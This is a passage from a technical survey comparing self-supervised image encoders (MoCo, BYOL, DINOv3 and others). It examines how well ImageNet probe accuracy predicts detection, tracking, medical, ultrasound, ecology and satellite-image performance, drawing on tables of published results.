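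| Pre-training | Linear probe (%) | VOC detection (AP) | COCO detection (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6 | 55.9 | – |
| SimCLR | 68.3 | 55.5 | 37.9 |
| SwAV | 69.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |
| MoCo v2 | 69.9 | 57.0 | 39.2 |
| SimSiam | 70.0 | 56.4 | 37.9 |
| BYOL | 70.6 | 55.3 | 37.9 |
| Supervised | – | 53.5 | 38.2 |
| None (random weights) | – | 33.8 | 26.4 |

BYOL has the best probe score in this group but the lowest VOC score of the self-supervised models. MoCo v1 is ten points behind BYOL on the probe but 0.6 AP ahead on VOC. These differences in detection are small. The self-supervised models are within 1.6 points of each other on COCO, while any kind of pre-training adds at least 11 points over random weights.

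Large gains on the probe also bring only small gains in detection. MoCo v2 adds a deeper projection head, stronger augmentations and a different learning-rate schedule to MoCo v1. *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2020) reports that these changes raised the probe score from 60.6% to 67.5% but VOC detection by only 1.1 AP. Training MoCo v2 for 800 epochs instead of 200 added another 3.6 points on the probe and 0.4 AP on VOC. In the reruns in *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning*, detection AP was 56.8 at both training lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 between runs.

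Huang, Kong and Zhang (2022), in *Revisiting the Critical Factors of Augmentation-Invariant Representation Learning*, tested whether contrastive methods, which use negatives, learn features better suited to locating objects, as BYOL's result seems to suggest. They did this by giving MoCo v2 and BYOL the same training details. They first added BYOL's refinements to MoCo v2, including the small predictor network and a loss that uses each view in both roles, and called the result MoCo v2+. They then trained both methods with SGD, the standard optimizer and the one MoCo uses, and with LARS, which is designed for very large batches and is used in BYOL's original recipe.

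They also used two versions of the detector. The C4 version takes features directly from one encoder stage. The FPN version combines features from several stages and passes them through new normalisation layers. All models trained for 200 epochs.

| Method | Optimizer | Linear probe (%) | COCO AP, C4 detector | COCO AP, FPN detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2+ | SGD | 72.0 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| MoCo v2+ | LARS | 72.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |
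| BYOL | SGD | 72.1 | 38.8 | 39.9 |
| BYOL | LARS | 72.4 | 35.3 | 40.8 |

Switching MoCo v2+ to the LARS optimizer raised its probe score by half a point but lowered its C4 detection score by 7.3 points. This drop is more than four times the gap between the best and worst methods in Chen and He's COCO results. With the FPN detector, the drop nearly disappears, and BYOL trained with LARS ranks first.

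Huang and colleagues traced the loss to the size of the weights. LARS, as BYOL uses it, does not penalise large weights in the normalisation layers, so the weights of the whole network grow much larger than under SGD. Detection researchers chose their usual fine-tuning settings for SGD-trained networks, and these settings work poorly with the larger weights. The new normalisation layers in the FPN detector rescale the features, which probably explains why that detector is not affected.

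To test this, they rescaled each weight vector of the LARS-trained BYOL to the length of the matching vector in an SGD-trained network, leaving its direction unchanged:

$$\mathbf{w}^{*} = \lVert \mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{SGD}} \rVert \cdot \frac{\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{LARS}}}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{LARS}} \rVert}$$

This step alone, with no further pre-training, raised BYOL's C4 score from 35.3 to 39.3, level with MoCo v2+. Searching for a better fine-tuning learning rate, as Chen and He did, raised it only to 37.9.

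The linear probe did not reveal the problem because its settings already matched the optimizer used to train each encoder. Huang and colleagues trained the probe's classifier with a learning rate of 30 for SGD-trained encoders and 0.8 for LARS-trained ones, but used the same detection settings for both.

Chen and He found that changing SimSiam's learning rate and weight decay raised its COCO detection score from 37.9 to 39.2 and left its ImageNet accuracy about the same. That 1.3-point gain equals the gap between BYOL and MoCo v2 in their table. So the best-known case of two methods swapping ranks between the probe and detection is weak evidence about the methods themselves. When Huang and colleagues matched the training details, three models with probe scores from 71.2% to 72.4% had COCO scores between 39.1 and 39.3. These models score so similarly on fine-tuned detection that small differences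 in set-up can reorder them.

### Classification with one per cent of the labels

Liu and colleagues list few-label results, with 1% or 10% of ImageNet's labels, for SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins but not for MoCo or SwAV. Their figures come from the original papers, whose models trained for 800 to 1,000 epochs, so the probe scores below are also from long training. The comparison includes DINO, which also trained on small crops, and VICReg to show how the strongest models rank.

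| Pre-training | Linear probe (%) | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 25.4 | 56.4 |
| SimCLR | 69.3 | 48.3 | 65.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2 | 55.0 | 69.7 |
| VICReg | 73.2 | 54.8 | 69.5 |
| BYOL | 74.3 | 53.2 | 68.8 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 52.2 | 68.2 |

SimCLR is the worst model both on the probe and with few labels, where it is about four to seven points behind the others with 1% of the labels. The probe agrees more closely with the few-label test than with detection, where SimCLR ties with BYOL. One reason is that the few-label test uses the same kind of photographs, the same 1,000 classes and the same accuracy score as the probe. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) groups the two as ImageNet evaluations, separate from transfer to other datasets.

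The other reason is that the encoder can change little when it is trained on so few labels. One per cent of ImageNet is about 12,800 images. Liu and colleagues train on them for 50 passes in batches of 1,024, which is roughly 600 updates. They train their detectors for 24,000 updates on VOC, and the standard COCO schedule has 90,000. Detection batches are much smaller, so the counts are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to matter. After 600 updates, the result still depends mostly on the pre-trained features, which are what the probe measures.

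The gap between BYOL and SimCLR fits this explanation. BYOL leads by 5.0 points on the linear probe, 4.9 with 1% of the labels and 3.2 with 10%. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* reports 76.0% for SimCLR and 77.7% for BYOL with all the labels, a gap of 1.7 points.

But among the best models, few-label accuracy does not closely follow probe accuracy. The four that score above 73% on the probe rank in nearly the reverse order with 1% of the labels, from Barlow Twins at 55.0% down to DINO at 52.2%. The gaps are small and might partly reflect how settings were chosen. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective*, for example, tries five learning rates and two training lengths, and reports the test accuracy of the best combination. A method whose developers searched more widely would have an advantage from the search itself.

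Huang and colleagues found the same difference between frozen and fine-tuned encoders on uneven versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. In these versions, a few classes have many images and the rest have few. Encoders with higher ImageNet probe scores did better when only a linear classifier was trained on the new data, but there was no clear trend after fine-tuning. The contrastive models beat BYOL in both tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that pushing the features of different images apart spreads the features more evenly, which helps rare classes.

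### Tracking with frozen features

Detection and few-label tests both change the encoder before scoring it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Do Different Tracking Tasks Require Different Appearance Models?*, built a test called UniTrack that leaves it frozen and adds no trained layers at all. It covers five video tasks:

- Single-object tracking follows one object, which a user marks with a box in the first frame.
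- Video object segmentation does the same with an exact outline instead of a box.
- Multi-object tracking links the boxes that a detector has drawn around people in each frame, so that each person keeps one identity.
- Multi-object tracking and segmentation links outlines instead of boxes.
- Pose tracking links sets of body joints.

The two tasks that start from a user's mark are propagation tasks: the program has to find where the object has gone. UniTrack carries an outline forward by matching features between frames, as in the DAVIS test. Each position j in the new frame gets a weighted average of the labels at positions i in earlier frames:

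$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, z_i, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\langle x_i, x_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\langle x_k, x_j\rangle/\tau)}$$

Here x is the feature vector at a position, z is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, and τ is 0.05. Suppose a new position has similarity 0.9 to a position inside the outline and 0.8 to one outside, and no other position matters. Its label is 0.88, so it counts as part of the object. UniTrack uses only the ten most similar positions. To track boxes, it instead searches the new frame for the area that best matches a template of the object.

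The other three are association tasks, because the positions are known in every frame and the program only has to decide which detection belongs to which person. UniTrack reconstructs the features of each earlier track from those of each new detection, and the reverse, and treats the two as more alike the better the reconstruction is. A standard matching algorithm then finds the best overall assignment of detections to tracks. UniTrack normally also predicts where each person is moving, but Wang and colleagues left this out when they compared encoders.

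They tested features from the last stage of the ResNet-50 (layer4) and the stage before it (layer3). Each cell below gives the layer3 score, then the layer4 score. Single-object tracking is scored by a measure of box overlap (AUC), and video segmentation by the average overlap of the outlined regions (J). The association tasks use IDF1, which is higher when a tracker keeps the same identity on the same person. Liu and colleagues reuse these numbers in their comparison.

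| Pre-training | Single object (AUC) | Video segmentation (J) | Multi-object, boxes (IDF1) | Multi-object, outlines (IDF1) | Poses (IDF1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 62.2 / 53.7 | 61.5 / 57.9 | 69.2 / 74.1 | 70.6 / 69.3 | 72.8 / 73.9 |
| SimCLR | 61.3 / 50.7 | 60.5 / 56.5 | 66.9 / 75.6 | 65.8 / 67.6 | 72.3 / 73.5 |
| MoCo v2 | 61.5 / 53.3 | 61.2 / 54.0 | 72.0 / 74.9 | 67.5 / 67.3 | 73.0 / 73.7 |
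| SwAV | 61.5 / 59.4 | 59.4 / 57.0 | 65.6 / 74.4 | 68.8 / 67.0 | 72.7 / 73.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 60.5 / 60.1 | 61.7 / 57.8 | 63.7 / 74.5 | 68.7 / 67.4 | 72.3 / 74.3 |
| BYOL | 58.9 / 56.8 | 58.8 / 54.3 | 65.3 / 74.9 | 70.1 / 66.8 | 72.4 / 73.8 |
| Supervised | 62.0 / 53.9 | 62.3 / 57.9 | 75.6 / 73.2 | 68.4 / 69.4 | 73.7 / 73.3 |

When each model uses its better layer, MoCo v1 ranks first on single-object tracking and on multi-object tracking with outlines, although it is the weakest of these models on ImageNet. BYOL ranks last on both propagation tasks. No self-supervised model beats the supervised one on all five tasks.

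Wang and colleagues compared the tracking scores of 16 models with their ImageNet accuracy and found no significant correlation. Pearson's r was −0.17 for single-object tracking, −0.38 for video segmentation, 0.10 for tracking boxes, 0.01 for tracking outlines and 0.20 for tracking poses. Rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.26. Sixteen models are too few to show that there is no relationship, because the approximate 95% interval around r = 0.20 runs from −0.33 to 0.63. The results do rule out a correlation close to the 0.93 that Ericsson and colleagues found for many-shot recognition.

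Training length may explain part of the negative correlation for video segmentation. UniTrack uses the weights each method's developers released, and five of the older models were trained for only 200 epochs. Those five average 61.3 on video segmentation, compared with 60.3 for the ten other self-supervised models in the correlation. Longer training or newer augmentations may raise ImageNet accuracy while slightly weakening the features this task needs.

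### Why the best layer differs by task

Every model in the table does better with layer3 on both propagation tasks, but on multi-object tracking with boxes, every self-supervised model does better with layer4, by 3 to 11 points. Resolution cannot explain this difference, because Wang and colleagues modified the network so that both layers produce feature maps of the same size.

A more likely reason is that the tasks match different things. To carry an outline forward, the program must match a point on a person's sleeve to the same point in the next frame, and not to the other sleeve or the wall behind it. Earlier research found that middle layers are best at this kind of fine matching. Linking two detections of one person is easier with features that stay the same when the person turns or moves, which later layers provide. This explanation is incomplete, because tracking with outlines also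 requires linking detections, yet five of the six self-supervised models do better on it with layer3.

SeLa-v2, a clustering method, is the most extreme case. It has the best single-object score of any model, 63.1 with layer3 features, but scores only 14.2 with layer4 features, below the 20.0 of a network with random weights. A standard linear probe on a ResNet-50 uses only the output of layer4, averaged over the whole image. It therefore doesn't measure the features of the layer that works best for propagation, which is probably one reason probe scores predict tracking so poorly.

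The choice of layer also matters more than the choice of method on some tasks. On multi-object tracking with boxes, the six self-supervised models score within 1.5 points of each other with the better layer, while using the wrong layer lowers Barlow Twins' score by 10.8 points.

### What a test without training isolates

UniTrack measures whether an object's frozen features resemble each other across frames more than they resemble the features of anything else. Fine-tuning hides this, because thousands of updates can rebuild the features for the new task, and the final score also depends on how well the pretrained weights suit the fine-tuning settings. UniTrack does not update the weights, so the mismatch with these settings that lowered BYOL's detection score by four points cannot arise in the same way.

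The scores still depend on how the tracker uses the features. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of tracking a single object. One slides the object's features from the first frame over the new frame and takes the best match. The other first solves a small regression problem for a template that separates the object from its surroundings, then updates the template as the video goes on. BYOL scored higher than MoCo v1 with the simple match (55.5 to 50.9) but lower with the regression (58.9 to 62.2). Switching between nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers similarly changes how some models rank on ImageNet.

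Tasks can also need opposite things from the same features. In the supplement to *Do Different Tracking Tasks Require Different Appearance Models?*, Wang and colleagues compared the tracking scores with the forty-task study's results on other tasks. Semantic segmentation scores correlated negatively with scores on video object segmentation (−0.50) and multi-object tracking with outlines (−0.41). Wang and colleagues suggest that segmentation benefits when two pedestrians have similar features, since both belong to the class "person", while a tracker needs those features to differ so that it doesn't confuse the two when they cross.

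The evidence for this conflict is weak. It comes from only 14 models, the confidence interval around the correlation of −0.50 just includes zero, and the segmentation scores fall unexpectedly into two groups, which might reflect training settings. The conflict is strongest for UniTrack's untrained heads, which compare whole feature vectors. A trained head could use some features to recognise the class and others to tell individuals apart, so one encoder might still work for both tasks. A similar split appears within tracking, where models that predict surface normals well tend to do better on multi-object tracking with boxes (r = 0.70) but worse on single-object tracking (r = −0.50).

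UniTrack also compares a general encoder with specialised systems, using a smaller ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with labels. On multi-object tracking, the encoder had an IDF1 of 71.8, while FairMOT, a system trained on 270,000 labelled boxes of people, scored 72.8 with the same detections. On video segmentation, it scored 58.4, compared with 79.2 for the best specialised system listed. Wang and colleagues attribute most propagation failures to drift, where a wrong estimate of the object's size in one frame carries over to the next. Association mistakes affect only one pair of frames, so some of the 20-point gap comes from the simple propagation method rather than the features.

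### Training images and tracking

Training on pixels or regions instead of whole images did not reliably help. PixPro, which matches pixels across two views, scored 56.4 on video segmentation, lower than all six self-supervised models in the table. DetCo, designed for detection, did well on video segmentation at 62.3 but was weaker on single-object tracking.

The training images may matter more. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so two random crops usually contain parts of the same thing, and matching them teaches the encoder to recognise that object. In a street scene with ten people, two crops may show different people. Matching those crops would train the encoder to ignore the differences a tracker uses to tell people apart.

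Video offers another way to obtain two views of one object. VFS is trained much like MoCo, SimCLR and BYOL, but on Kinetics, a large collection of video clips. It scored highest of any self-supervised ResNet-50 on video segmentation (62.8) and on multi-object tracking with boxes (77.0) and outlines (71.0). Wang and colleagues consider the training data the most important difference between VFS and the other methods, although they did not test this by training one method on each kind of data. On single-object tracking, however, VFS scored 60.3, behind MoCo v1, the oldest method in the table.

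## Specialist images and recent large models

The results so far come mostly from ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet. The largest encoders of 2025 have about 300 times as many weights and learned from more than 1,000 times as many images. This increase in scale might close the gap between scores on ImageNet and scores on other tasks. It might also produce features that work on images unlike web photographs, such as tissue slides or ultrasound scans.

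### DINOv3

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim of this kind in *DINOv3*, the report on Meta's successor to DINOv2. They argue that a single frozen encoder can serve as a "universal visual encoder". Their main model is a Vision Transformer with 6.7 billion weights, six times as many as DINOv2, and it learns from the same image-level and patch-level tasks. They trained it for a million steps of 4,096 images each, then added a stage to repair the patch features, which deteriorate in long runs. Meta also trained smaller networks, with 21 to 840 million weights, to imitate the large one, and most outside tests use these.

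Siméoni and colleagues started with a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram images. They grouped the pool into clusters and sampled the clusters evenly, which left 1.689 billion images. They also retrieved images from the pool that resemble those in selected datasets, and added public datasets, including ImageNet. One training batch in ten contains only ImageNet images.

DINOv3 compares its large model with the best public encoders, keeping all of them frozen. The classification, segmentation and depth tests train a linear layer on the features, while the tracking test uses them without any training. PEcore and SigLIP 2 were trained to match images with their captions. AM-RADIO was trained to imitate several other encoders, including DINOv2 and a caption-trained model. Web-DINO is an earlier attempt to scale DINO to 7 billion weights.

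| Encoder | Training | ImageNet probe (%) | Segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU, %) | Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) | Tracking, DAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | captions | 89.3 | 38.9 | 0.590 | 49.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | captions | 89.1 | 42.7 | 0.494 | 62.9 |
| DINOv3 | self-supervised | 88.4 | 55.9 | 0.309 | 83.3 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | imitation of several encoders | 88.0 | 53.0 | 0.340 | 81.4 |
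| DINOv2 | self-supervised | 87.3 | 49.5 | 0.372 | 76.6 |
| Web-DINO | self-supervised | 85.9 | 42.7 | 0.466 | 69.5 |
| Franca | self-supervised | 84.8 | 46.3 | 0.445 | 66.5 |

PEcore ranks first on ImageNet and last on segmentation, depth and tracking. Across the seven encoders, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and performance on each of the other three tasks is between −0.25 and −0.32. Among the five encoders not trained on captions, it is at least 0.9. Seven encoders is a very small sample, but in these models the mismatch between ImageNet accuracy and dense features clearly comes from comparing encoders trained in different ways.

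PEcore, which is trained on captions, averages 94.5% on 12 small classification datasets, slightly above DINOv3's 93.0%. The gap is much larger when the task requires reading text in the image. PEcore reaches 94.8% on traffic signs and 99.0% on a set of logos, while DINOv3 reaches 87.5% and 86.3%. Siméoni and colleagues attribute this to the lack of text in DINOv3's training, which makes it hard to learn what written characters mean. DINOv3 is much better at finding other pictures of the same object, scoring 55.4 on artworks from the Metropolitan Museum, compared with 10.6 for PEcore.

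Motion is another weak point. On Something-Something V2, a set of video clips in which the action matters more than the objects, DINOv3 classifies 70.1% of clips correctly, compared with 73.8% for V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised model trained on video.

Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with specialist systems by keeping it frozen and training larger task-specific networks on top. On COCO detection, this gave 65.6 AP, versus 65.4 for the best fine-tuned system. On ADE20K segmentation, it tied the best earlier system at 63.0 mIoU. It set records for depth estimation on four of five datasets, but an older system made smaller average errors on the fifth.

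By the standard of Qiang and colleagues, which requires performance comparable to the best task-specific model, this is the best evidence so far for a universal encoder. But the added networks contribute much of the performance. The segmentation network has 927 million trainable weights, about 40 times as many as a whole ResNet-50, and it adds 7 points to the 55.9 that a linear layer reaches. This result shows that the frozen features contain the necessary information, but it is weaker evidence that a small project could easily extract it.

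The best layer still depends on the task, as it did in the tracking study. Across DINOv3's 40 layers, performance on classification and segmentation improves steadily towards the end, but performance on depth estimation, tracking and matching points between views peaks around layer 32. The final layer is only slightly worse on these three tasks, so using it sacrifices much less performance than it did with the ResNet-50 encoders.

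### How the choice of training images changes the ranking

Siméoni and colleagues also trained the model on different selections of images and compared the results. This isolates the effect of the data better than any comparison between published models can. To save time, they ran 200,000 training steps instead of a million.

| Test | Raw pool | Clustering | Retrieval | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
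| ImageNet k-NN (%) | 80.1 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| ImageNet probe (%) | 84.8 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| ObjectNet (%) | 70.3 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 72.8 |
| iNaturalist 2021 (%) | 70.1 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| Paris landmarks | 63.3 | 85.2 | 82.7 | 85.9 |

ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles, iNaturalist covers many plant and animal species, and the last row measures how well the features find other photographs of the same Paris landmark. Selection by retrieval gives better results on ImageNet and iNaturalist, while selection by clustering gives better results on ObjectNet and landmarks. The mixture beats both on all five tests.

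Training on the clustered images instead of the raw pool adds only 0.6 points on the ImageNet probe and slightly lowers the k-NN score, but it adds 11 points on species and 22 on landmarks. The choice of training images can therefore change results on other tasks substantially while barely changing the ImageNet score.

Retrieval's advantage may not carry over to new tasks, because the method selects images that resemble existing datasets for common applications. The experiment also leaves out dense tasks, so it doesn't show whether image selection affects segmentation in the same way.

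### Medical scans and tissue slides

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the distilled versions of DINOv3 on medical images in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* They always kept the encoder frozen, and trained a linear layer for X-rays and CT scans and somewhat larger heads for tissue slides and segmentation. Their main classification score is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.

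| Images and task | DINOv3 (best version) | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 14 conditions | 0.787 | 0.777 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 0.871 | 0.883 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Chest CT, 18 abnormalities | 0.798 | 0.731 (CT-CLIP) |
| Lymph node slides, tumour detection | 0.840 | 0.965 (UNI) |

On X-rays, DINOv3 matches BiomedCLIP, which learned from images and captions in research articles. It beats CT-CLIP on CT scans, but CT-CLIP is a weak specialist because it had only about 50,000 training samples.

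On tissue slides, DINOv3 is no better than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which scores 0.842. UNI learned from tissue images by DINOv2's method, so the objective can hardly explain its lead of 0.125. Size is also an unlikely explanation, because the smallest DINOv3 (0.840) did better than the next size up (0.805). The most likely cause is the training images. Tumours show up in the texture and arrangement of cells, which ordinary photographs rarely contain.

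DINOv3 did worst on electron micrographs of brain tissue and on PET scans, which record metabolic activity. On whole-body PET and CT scans, it reached a Dice coefficient of at most 14.5 out of 100, compared with 62.5 for the best specialist network. The Dice coefficient is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difference between these images and the natural photographs DINOv3 learned from. But DINOv3 was also at a disadvantage in the comparison, because the specialist networks trained all their weights on the target scans, while the DINOv3 encoder stayed frozen and processed each volume one slice at a time. Given CT alone, the DINOv3 systems scored zero on tumours and in some cases labelled every point as background, which suggests that training the head also failed.

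The study does not compare DINOv3 with other general encoders, but comparing DINOv3's three sizes gives a small test of whether ImageNet rank predicts rank on medical images. ImageNet accuracy, measured with corrected labels, rises with size from 87.0% to 89.3% to 90.2%. The order is the same for the 14 chest conditions, though the gains are tiny. On CT the middle size is best, and on tissue slides the smallest beats the middle one.

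The ranking among specialist encoders also varies. Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, trained a pathology encoder with 1.1 billion weights on 500 million image tiles from about 575,000 slides, using DINO-style objectives. They measured whether a tile's nearest neighbours in feature space show the same kind of tissue but come from a different hospital. A low score means that the features group slides by hospital because of differences in scanners and stains.

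On one set of breast cancer slides, this score ranged from 0.019 to 0.836 among seven pathology encoders, and HERO was the best. On a benchmark of mostly tile-level classification and segmentation, the order at the top was reversed:

| Encoder | Robustness to hospital (average) | Classification and segmentation (average) |
|---|---|---|
| HERO | 0.892 | 0.780 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.786 |
| UNI2 | 0.757 | 0.793 |

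The three encoders are nearly tied in the last column but differ far more in robustness, which a standard classification average would miss. HERO's training randomly altered the stain colours of each tile, which directly encourages robust features. Li and colleagues compare HERO only with other pathology encoders, so the comparison between DINOv3 and UNI remains the best evidence on whether a general model can match a specialist on tissue.

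### Ultrasound

*UltraBench 2* (Radhachandran, Tupper et al., 2026) compares 12 ultrasound encoders with four distilled versions of DINOv3 on 10 segmentation and 11 classification tasks, each with at most 1,000 labelled training examples. It tests every model both frozen and fine-tuned, with five random seeds. Classification scores are macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights every class equally.

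After fine-tuning, a DINOv3 model was the best of 16 models at outlining tumours and other diseased tissue, with an average Dice score of 0.794. It is a ConvNeXt rather than a Vision Transformer. URFM-L, the strongest ultrasound encoder on these tasks, averaged 0.782. The DINOv3 model came fourth at outlining healthy organs, but its 0.004 gap to the leader was within the margin of error.

Specialist models keep an advantage in diagnosis. URFM-L scored 0.645 on disease classification, compared with 0.583 for the best DINOv3 model. URFM was trained on about a million ultrasound images to predict BiomedCLIP's features. Radhachandran and colleagues think the key to its lead is that it gained medical knowledge from both the images and BiomedCLIP.

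Specialist models also regain their advantage in segmentation when the encoder is frozen. On the four disease tasks, URFM-L averages 0.739 and the best DINOv3 model 0.675. Radhachandran and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes up for the difference between web images and ultrasound, which frozen features cannot do. Even so, training on ultrasound evidently does not guarantee better ultrasound features. The frozen DINOv3 model ranks fourth of the 16, ahead of nine ultrasound encoders, although its lead over some of them is tiny.

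Some of the tasks are too small to rank models reliably. The test set for fatty liver disease has 11 patients, and frozen encoders score from 0.389 to 1.000 on it. URFM-L scores 0.389, which lowers its disease classification average with frozen encoders to 0.551, below the 0.583 of the largest DINOv3 Vision Transformer. Without this task, URFM-L leads by 0.575 to 0.542.

UltraBench 2 does not use ImageNet accuracy as a predictor, but the four DINOv3 models allow a rough check. The larger Vision Transformer has the highest ImageNet accuracy of the four, but both ConvNeXts are better at outlining diseased tissue. This may be partly because Radhachandran and colleagues paired the ConvNeXts with a different segmentation head.

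### Ecology

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tests how well ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on specialist images. It has nine ecology tasks, including identifying pressed plants, recognising individual beluga whales and classifying what animals do in drone videos. Stevens froze 46 encoders, trained a simple classifier on each task and averaged the scores, most of which are macro F1.

ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the average ecology score, with a 95% interval of 20% to 58%. The rank correlation between the two was 0.55 across all 46 encoders and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet. In the forty-task study, ImageNet accuracy explained about 86% of the variation in many-shot recognition with frozen encoders.

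Stevens concludes that choosing between two models by their ImageNet scores gives the wrong one about 22% of the time, and about 30% among the stronger models. He uses the formula (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, but that formula is exact for Kendall's tau, a different measure of rank agreement. If the scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, the same correlations imply error rates nearer 31% and 36%.

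The drop in correlation above 75% is less certain than it looks. Comparing only models with similar ImageNet scores weakens the correlation, even when the underlying relationship is unchanged. The interval for the stronger models, 0.15 to 0.65, also contains the value for the full set. The paper gives different figures in one passage, a fall from 0.82 to 0.55.

Some of the mismatch comes from the specialists in the comparison. Stevens lists the best model from each of 11 families, and these are eight of them:

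| Encoder | Training | ImageNet probe (%) | Ecology average | Pressed plants | Fungi | Mammal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | web images and captions | 88.9 | 43.5 | 65.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 |
| SigLIP | web images and captions | 87.8 | 42.0 | 63.7 | 38.6 | 66.3 |
| DINOv2 | self-supervised | 86.7 | 41.7 | 64.3 | 34.2 | 57.1 |
| AIMv2 | web images and captions | 86.7 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 68.8 |
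| CLIP | web images and captions | 83.9 | 36.7 | 53.6 | 27.7 | 62.8 |
| BioCLIP 2 | organisms and their names | 80.0 | 41.7 | 73.1 | 51.0 | 46.4 |
| BioCLIP | organisms and their names | 58.5 | 34.3 | 52.6 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| V-JEPA | self-supervised, video | 49.0 | 22.9 | 13.4 | 20.8 | 38.2 |

The six general encoders here rank in the same order on ecology as on ImageNet, apart from the tie between DINOv2 and AIMv2. SAM 2, a general segmentation model, scores lowest on both. BioCLIP breaks the pattern, because its 58.5% on ImageNet is 25 points behind CLIP, yet it comes within 2.4 points of CLIP on ecology. So ImageNet accuracy seems to be a fair guide to choosing among general encoders for this benchmark, but a poor guide to whether a specialist would do better. These seven models are the best of their families, however, and the two rankings may agree less closely across all 46.

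Whether a general model matches a specialist depends on the task. BioCLIP 2 ties with DINOv2 on average and is well ahead on plants and fungi, where the task is to identify species. It falls far behind on mammal behaviour, which has little to do with species names. SigLIP 2 has the best average, but it has about a billion weights and takes larger images than BioCLIP 2, which might account for its 1.8-point lead.

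On some tasks, none of these frozen encoders comes close to a specialist system. The best of them scores 9.2 at recognising individual belugas, while a system built for that task scores 66.5. The 2020 results on skin lesions were an earlier example of top ImageNet models doing badly on unfamiliar images.

### One recipe, two sets of images

The comparisons above change the training images, the encoder's size and its objective together. DINOv3 keeps DINOv2's basic method but changes all its other main ingredients. PEcore and SigLIP 2 learn from captions and trained on tens of billions of image–text pairs. A larger encoder is not always better, since Web-DINO, with 7 billion weights, segments images worse than DINOv2, with 1.1 billion. Web-DINO also trails DINOv3 by 13 points on ADE20K. This gap has at least two possible causes, because Web-DINO's developers did not curate its training images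 as Meta curated DINOv3's, and it lacks DINOv3's extra stage for repairing patch features.

Siméoni and colleagues come closer to a controlled test with satellite images. They trained a second 7-billion-parameter model with the same recipe on 493 million satellite images and compared it with the one trained on web images, keeping both encoders frozen.

| Task | Web images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
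| Tree height in France (mean error, lower is better) | 2.17 | 2.02 |
| Tree height, unfamiliar regions (mean error, lower is better) | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Classification, average of six tasks (%) | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Segmentation, average of six tasks (mIoU, %) | 75.9 | 75.0 |
| Object segmentation, iSAID (mIoU, %) | 71.4 | 64.8 |
| Object detection, DIOR (AP) | 80.5 | 76.6 |

The satellite model is better at estimating tree height, which depends on how shadows and textures look from orbit. The web model is as good or better at classifying and segmenting things on the ground. Both beat earlier satellite models that were fine-tuned on the six classification and six segmentation tasks and used more colour bands.

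Even these two models differ in more than the kind of images used. The web model was trained on more than three times as many distinct images, and for a million steps before the final stages, compared with 100,000 for the satellite model. Longer training might explain why the web model is better at naming and outlining, but it less easily explains why the model is worse on tree height. The height results are therefore the stronger evidence that specialist images help.

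Several ultrasound encoders were also trained, without labels, on datasets that UltraBench 2 uses for testing, which complicates the comparison. URFM-L scores highest at classifying healthy anatomy and image quality, but its training set included both datasets used for those tasks. The best model with no known overlap between its training and test images is a DINOv3 model, which scores 0.716.

Web-trained encoders have the same problem, but it is harder to see. DINOv3's training set includes ImageNet and images chosen for their resemblance to other datasets, so its scores on those datasets partly reflect familiarity with similar images. Its Instagram images may also include fetal scans, which parents often post, and holiday photographs of the Paris landmarks in the retrieval test. Researchers could in principle check the 1.7 billion images for near-copies of test images, but this would miss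 different photographs of the same building.

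## Which training choices cause the gap: controlled experiments

Published encoders differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which training choice makes a model good at classifying objects but worse at segmenting or tracking them. That takes experiments that change one choice and hold the rest fixed. Researchers have tried this for augmentations, matching whole images versus patches, training length, and the layer that supplies the features, but several of the experiments also changed a second thing.

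### Colour, rotation and texture

Most methods that match two views of a photograph distort its colours, so their encoders may lose colour information. Ericsson and colleagues tested this on their 14 encoders by reconstructing photographs from their features. For each photograph, they trained a new image-generating network until the frozen encoder produced nearly the same features for the generated image as for the original. The generated image needs the right colours to match the original's features only if those features record colour.

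The supervised encoder produced much cleaner colours than the self-supervised ones, especially in the red and blue channels. Ericsson and colleagues suspect that heavy colour distortion during training is the cause, and they advise caution in using such features where colour matters. Their test cannot confirm this, because the encoders also differ in whether they learned from labels. Among the 14 encoders, higher ImageNet accuracy correlated with smaller errors (r = −0.69 for overall visual difference and −0.56 for the red channel), so higher accuracy did not come with greater colour loss.

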